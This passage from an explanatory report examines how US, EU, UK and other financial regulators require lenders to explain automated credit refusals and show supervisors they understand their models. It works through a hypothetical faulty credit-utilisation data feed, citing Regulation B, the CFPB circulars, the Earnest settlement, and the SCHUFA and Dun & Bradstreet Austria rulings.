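| European Union | The bank, as deployer and perhaps also as provider | Competent overseers with authority, a way to detect anomalies, a way to stop the system, and logs | Yes, with fines for the organisation |
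| Australia | The bank and its accountable persons | Reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches, and management of the supplier's risks | Yes |
| Hong Kong | The board and senior management | Governance of the scoring model. The 2024 circular would matter if generative AI made the decisions | Mostly guidance, which the regulator uses in supervision |
| Canada | The bank, including the people it assigns to own and review the model | An inventory entry, a risk rating, and monitoring that could detect bad inputs | Guidance, which the regulator expects banks to follow |

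The lender's manager would be in the weakest position in the UK and Australia, where a regulator could examine his conduct as well as the bank's. He approved the feed without asking how anyone would notice a change. He could argue that the supplier had a good reputation, but the TSB case suggests that this wouldn't help him much. He could also argue that the error was hard to see, which might help, but only if he had set up a reasonable way of looking for errors.

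## What explanations do financial regulators require?

The lender may have to explain the same refusals to both the applicants and its supervisor. It can satisfy one and still breach its duties to the other.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. When Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, its members thought applicants would benefit from learning the specific reason, such as a recent change of job, and not just that they didn't meet the lender's standards. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices* quotes their reasoning.

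Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, requires lenders to send an adverse action notice. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application. It can state its reasons in the notice, or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them and then answer within 30 days. The main rules on the reasons are:

- They must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. A lender can't just tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.
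- They must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. It can't leave out a principal reason because the applicant might find it odd. The official example is the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number, although more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

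The last rule matters a great deal for the faulty feed because a notice can list credit utilisation as a reason without giving the figure or even indicating that it was too high.

The official commentary lets a lender choose the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. For the applicant who scored 550, the comparison with all applicants makes utilisation the main reason. But suppose the lender's borrowers who score just above 600 earn £48,000 on average, use 80% of their available credit and have lived at their address for five years. Compared with them, she lost 26 points on income, 15 on time at her address and 10 on utilisation, which makes income the main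 reason. The lender could therefore follow the commentary and give her a different main reason depending on which comparison it chose.

### The CFPB's two circulars

Regulation B has no exemption for complex models, but some lenders use models so opaque that they can't tell why an applicant was rejected. The CFPB took the view in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender can't argue in its defense that it doesn't understand its own methods. If it uses a tool such as SHAP to explain the model afterwards, it must be able to check that the tool's approximations are accurate.

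In September 2023 the CFPB issued a second circular, later published as *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), on the checklist of reasons in its own sample forms. If the true reason isn't on the list, the lender must write it in, and it breaks the law if it ticks the nearest box instead. For example, if a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" probably doesn't comply. If it cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

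The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew that day under a new policy of generally not issuing guidance. The notice of withdrawal didn't question the content of any of them, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the notice described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

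The withdrawal changed the law very little, because the circulars imposed no duties of their own and mostly repeated the Act, Regulation B and its official commentary. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it scored. The practical loss may be greater, because a lender now has less reason to expect the bureau to pursue it over a vague notice.

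Regulation B changed in 2026, mainly in its rules on discrimination. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (National Law Review, 2026) lists three core changes, none of which concerns notices. The most important removes liability for disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and did not change state discrimination laws (Mondaq, *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). Opponents are challenging it in court, and Illinois has adopted its own disparate impact standard for credit decisions (Ballard Spahr, *Mortgage Banking Update*, 2026).

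Liput (2026) writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms in May 2026. His description closely matches Circular 2022-03, so he may have confused the two. The regulation contains the duty either way, so lenders should rely on it.

### Earnest's drop-down menu

States can still enforce these duties. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Most of the case was about alleged discrimination, including through a model that used the average default rate at an applicant's college. Earnest denied the allegations.

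The state also alleged that some of Earnest's refusal notices were wrong. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, employees who refused an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked reasons that had counted against applicants, such as the ranking of their school, and employees picked a different reason when the true one was missing.

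Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons for refusals automatically. When this model failed to produce a specific reason, the application went to an employee, who had to work one out "without insight" into how the lending model had reached its decision. An employee in that position can do little except choose a reason that sounds right, and the applicant would have had no way to tell it from a true one.

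Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending decisions. This goes further than Regulation B, which doesn't require any particular kind of model. Earnest must also be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice, and keep the inputs, the model's prediction and the outcome for every application. The settlement binds only Earnest. It doesn't define "interpretable", so Earnest and the state could disagree about whether, for example, an explainable boosting machine qualifies.

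### What can a refused applicant in the European Union ask for?

European data protection law puts more weight on what the applicant can find out by asking. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to a copy of her personal data and any available information about where it came from. If an organisation makes a significant decision about her solely by automated means, she can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts such decisions. Where they are allowed for a contract, she can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request.

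In the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected credit agencies' argument that these rules didn't cover them because the banks made the decisions. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, supplied a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, an applicant might get no explanation from either company, because the bank wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency wouldn't have to explain it.

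The ruling also weakens the defence that a human took the final decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. A score that a loan officer nearly always follows therefore still falls under Article 22.

The lender's supplier is in a different position from SCHUFA because it sends a utilisation figure, one of three inputs, and the lender's own model produces the score. So the applicant would direct her questions about the decision to the lender, though she could still ask the supplier for the data it holds about her.

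*SCHUFA* did not settle how much an organisation has to explain. The Court addressed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. She asked how the assessment had reached that result, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, partly citing trade secrecy.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, which rules out a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. The lender, for example, could tell its applicant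 that a utilisation of 0.4 would have been low enough.

An organisation that believes its answer would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a general rule where it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

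Trade secrecy would be a weak excuse for hiding the faulty figure. A competitor might learn something useful from the lender's weights, and a dishonest applicant might use them to decide which facts to falsify, but neither would gain anything from learning that the lender recorded one woman's utilisation as 0.9.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to ask the deployer of most kinds of high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help a loan applicant even if a loan officer approved the refusal. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

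It is unclear whether anyone refused a loan can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the EU's postponement to December 2027 was aimed at the chapter on high-risk systems, which doesn't include Article 86. An applicant could therefore argue that the right already applies. The lender could reply that its system doesn't count as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply. Until a court settles this, applicants would do better to rely on the GDPR.

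They may also have a more practical right under the new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender refuses someone after consulting a credit database, it must tell her the result of that consultation, which database it used and which categories of data it took into account. If an automated system helped to assess her, she can ask for a clear explanation and for a person to review the decision. If "the result" includes the utilisation figure, the lender would have to tell her it was 0.9 even if she didn't ask.

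### Automated decisions in the United Kingdom

The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. In most cases, organisations can now make significant decisions by solely automated means, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

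A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, meaning automated analysis of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The government can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

The UK's data protection regulator said in AI guidance written under the old law that reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and that their involvement must be more than a token gesture. They should weigh the recommendation, all the available input data and other factors.

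The lender's refusals are solely automated because the letters go out before anyone looks at them. If reviewers had to approve each refusal first, the lender might claim that a human was involved. That claim would be weak if a reviewer had only five minutes and a score with nothing to check it against, particularly if she almost never disagreed with the score.

The definition creates an awkward incentive. Suppose the lender gave each reviewer 20 minutes and real authority, but still showed her the same false 0.9. The reviewer's involvement might well be meaningful, and the safeguards for automated decisions would then no longer apply. The applicant would lose her specific right to contest the refusal, even though her case had received more human attention. She would still have the right to see her data and have it corrected, and could complain to the lender and the Financial Ombudsman Service.

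UK courts may take account of *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but they don't have to follow either because the Court of Justice decided both after Brexit. The UK also has no close equivalent of the adverse action notice. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that refuses someone credit because of information from a credit reference agency must usually tell them so and give them the agency's contact details, but it doesn't have to say what the information was.

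### Two letters to the same applicant

Suppose the lender operates in the United States, and the applicant who scored 550 asked to borrow £6,000. This letter would be deficient:

> We have considered your application for a £6,000 loan. Unfortunately, you did not meet our lending criteria or reach the score we require.

It gives only the two reasons that Regulation B expressly rules out, and it doesn't tell her that she can ask for better ones. The lender could replace it with this:

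> We have declined your application for a £6,000 loan. The main reasons were your income and how long you have lived at your current address. We also used information from a credit reporting company, whose name, address and telephone number are below. The company did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You can ask it for a free copy of your report within 60 days, and you can dispute anything in the report that is inaccurate or incomplete.

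The lender would add its name and address, the standard notice that federal law forbids discrimination in lending, the name of the agency that supervises it, and details of any credit score it used. The letter would then probably be adequate, because the reasons accurately describe factors in the lender's model and the lender chose them by an accepted method, the comparison with borderline borrowers.

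But it doesn't reveal the error. She does earn £35,000 and has lived at her address for two years, so she has no reason to doubt the decision. A cautious lender whose model has only three inputs might list them all, but a lender can't sensibly list thirty, so a false figure ranked fifth might never appear in any notice.

If the letter gave "proportion of available credit in use" as a reason, it would name the right factor but not the false figure. She knows she uses 30% of her credit, and might conclude that this lender considers 30% too much. She could detect the error from the letter only if the lender volunteered that it had recorded 90%.

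Her credit report might not help either. The update left out two unused cards when it calculated her utilisation, but the supplier's records may still list all three cards correctly. She would then see £1,800 of debt against £6,000 of credit and find nothing to dispute. The table shows how much each right would help her.

| What she can use | What she would receive | Would it reveal the 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
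| Adverse action notice (US) | The principal reasons | Only if the lender volunteers the figure |
| Copy of her credit report (US) | The information in the company's file | Perhaps not, if the file is right and the calculation is wrong |
| Access to her personal data (EU and UK) | The data the lender holds about her, and any available information about its source | Yes, if the lender kept the figure and hands it over |
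| Explanation of an automated decision (EU and UK) | How the lender used her data to reach the result | Probably, if it tells her what utilisation would have been low enough |
| Human review (EU and UK) | A new look at the decision | Only if the reviewer compares the figure with her statements |
| Article 86 of the AI Act (EU, once it applies) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Possibly |

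Access to her data is the most useful of these because it doesn't depend on how the lender ranks its reasons, though it is only as complete as the lender's audit trail. If the lender deleted the 0.9 after making the decision, it could comply with her request without showing her that score.

Monthly complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, and the most common kind concerned inaccurate information, according to Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* (2026). A complaint doesn't prove that there was an error. But complaints also come only from people who noticed a problem, and someone applying to a lender might never notice one.

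### What must a firm show its supervisor?

A regulator needs to know whether the lender understands its system well enough to rely on it, and 3,000 refusal letters would do little to show that. Expectations differ between countries, but they generally cover a model's design, limits and outcomes. The table applies these to the lender, although no regulator prescribes this exact list.

| Subject | What the lender would show | What a supervisor might notice |
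|---|---|---|
| Design | What the model is for, where its inputs come from, how it combines them, and why the lender chose it over simpler or more complex models | A third of the inputs come from an outside supplier |
| Limits | Where tests found the model unreliable, and what happens if an input is missing or wrong | Nobody tested what happens if a possible but false figure arrives |
| Outcomes | Refusals, defaults, complaints and reversed decisions over time and for different groups | The lender watches its total refusal rate, which would take days to reveal 50 extra refusals a day |

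In *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong examine how such expectations apply to AI. They work at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, but their paper isn't binding. They point out that most international standards don't mention explainability directly. Banks still need it, because they can't document a model, have it independently reviewed or justify its results unless somebody understands it.

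Banks may be unable to meet these expectations with the most complex models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that the usual explanation methods can be unstable or misleading, so producing SHAP values doesn't solve the problem. They suggest that supervisors openly accept a trade-off, in which a bank could use a model that performs better but is harder to explain, provided that it assesses and controls the risks. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain kinds of exposure, or set a minimum level of capital whatever the model calculates.

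That seems sensible for a bank's own losses, which a capital requirement can cushion. It works less well for refused applicants, who don't benefit from the bank's capital. A US bank might persuade its supervisor that an opaque lending model is accurate and well controlled, and still violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act because it can't tell applicants the principal reasons it refused them.

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, argued in *Big Data meets artificial intelligence* (2018) that supervisors shouldn't accept models that firms present as unexplainable black boxes. It later consulted banks and insurers on machine learning in risk models, together with Germany's central bank, and took a more gradual approach. A firm that chooses a hard-to-explain model has to weigh this drawback against the gain in performance. The two authorities also cautioned that explanation tools are themselves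 models, with their own weaknesses. BaFin therefore doesn't ban complex models, but a firm can't answer a supervisor's questions by pointing to their complexity.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on model risk management lets a bank consider explainability when it grades a model's complexity. A model that is harder to interpret can therefore receive a higher risk grade and closer scrutiny. The complexity grade doesn't reflect bad data, so a bank should assess the quality of its inputs separately from the model.

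Singapore's draft guidelines on AI risk included transparency and explainability among the controls that firms should apply in proportion to risk. The Monetary Authority of Singapore had already published principles on the use of AI and data analytics in 2018. Under these principles, a firm should tell customers who ask what data it used to make a decision about them and how the data affected the decision. The principles aren't law, but a firm that followed them would have to tell the lender's applicant about her utilisation. If the firm also gave her the figure, she could see that it was wrong.

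Supervisors' tools can also reveal problems that no individual explanation would. By comparing several lenders, a supervisor might see that all those using the same data feed began refusing slightly more people on the same day. In the United States, the CFPB's revised examination procedures of July 2026 dropped references to disparate impact but kept a module on model risks, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures* (2026). Ballard Spahr's September *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that state supervisors have also published a framework for examining AI.

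### Do these duties reward plausible reasons?

Critics object that firms required to give reasons learn to produce them whether or not they are true. An applicant whose letter gives "income" as the reason can't inspect the model to check, and a regulator will rarely test one letter out of thousands. A firm therefore runs little risk by choosing a plausible reason, and the least controversial reason attracts the fewest disputes. Earnest's employees allegedly did something similar, without any elaborate plan to deceive, because they had to choose a reason from a menu.

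Even a firm that gives only true reasons has some choice, because Regulation B accepts more than one way of ranking them.

Defenders of the duty to explain decisions reply that its purpose is to let people contest them. In the legislative history that the CFPB quotes, Congress wanted a refused applicant to be able "to rectify the mistake" if the lender had acted on bad information. A reason can serve that purpose without fully explaining the model, as long as it gives the applicant something she can check. The duty also gives lenders a reason to avoid models they can't explain.

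The reply is convincing when the applicant gets her data along with the reason, but much weaker when she gets only the reason, as US law allows. The reasons the lender gave its applicant, "income" and "length of residence", were probably lawful but gave her nothing to contest.

Giving people more detail about a model does not reliably help them recognise its errors. In the FCA's experiment with credit decisions, people who saw the exact decision rule were worse at recognising wrong refusals than people who saw the data with averages for past applicants. The Court of Justice's ruling that a formula is not a meaningful explanation is consistent with this result.

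Regulators could improve the duty with two changes that need fairly little work. They could require the lender to print the recorded figure beside each reason, along with the other main figures it used and their sources. They could also require the lender to choose its method for ranking reasons in advance and test the results on a sample of letters. For example, the lender could change the factor a letter names, rerun the decision, and check whether the score moves as the letter implies.

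Printing the figures makes letters longer, leads some people to dispute figures that are correct, and reveals more about someone's finances if a letter reaches the wrong address. But the lender wrongly refuses 50 people a day while the feed is faulty. If only one in ten of them noticed the 90% and objected, the lender would get five complaints a day about the same figure.
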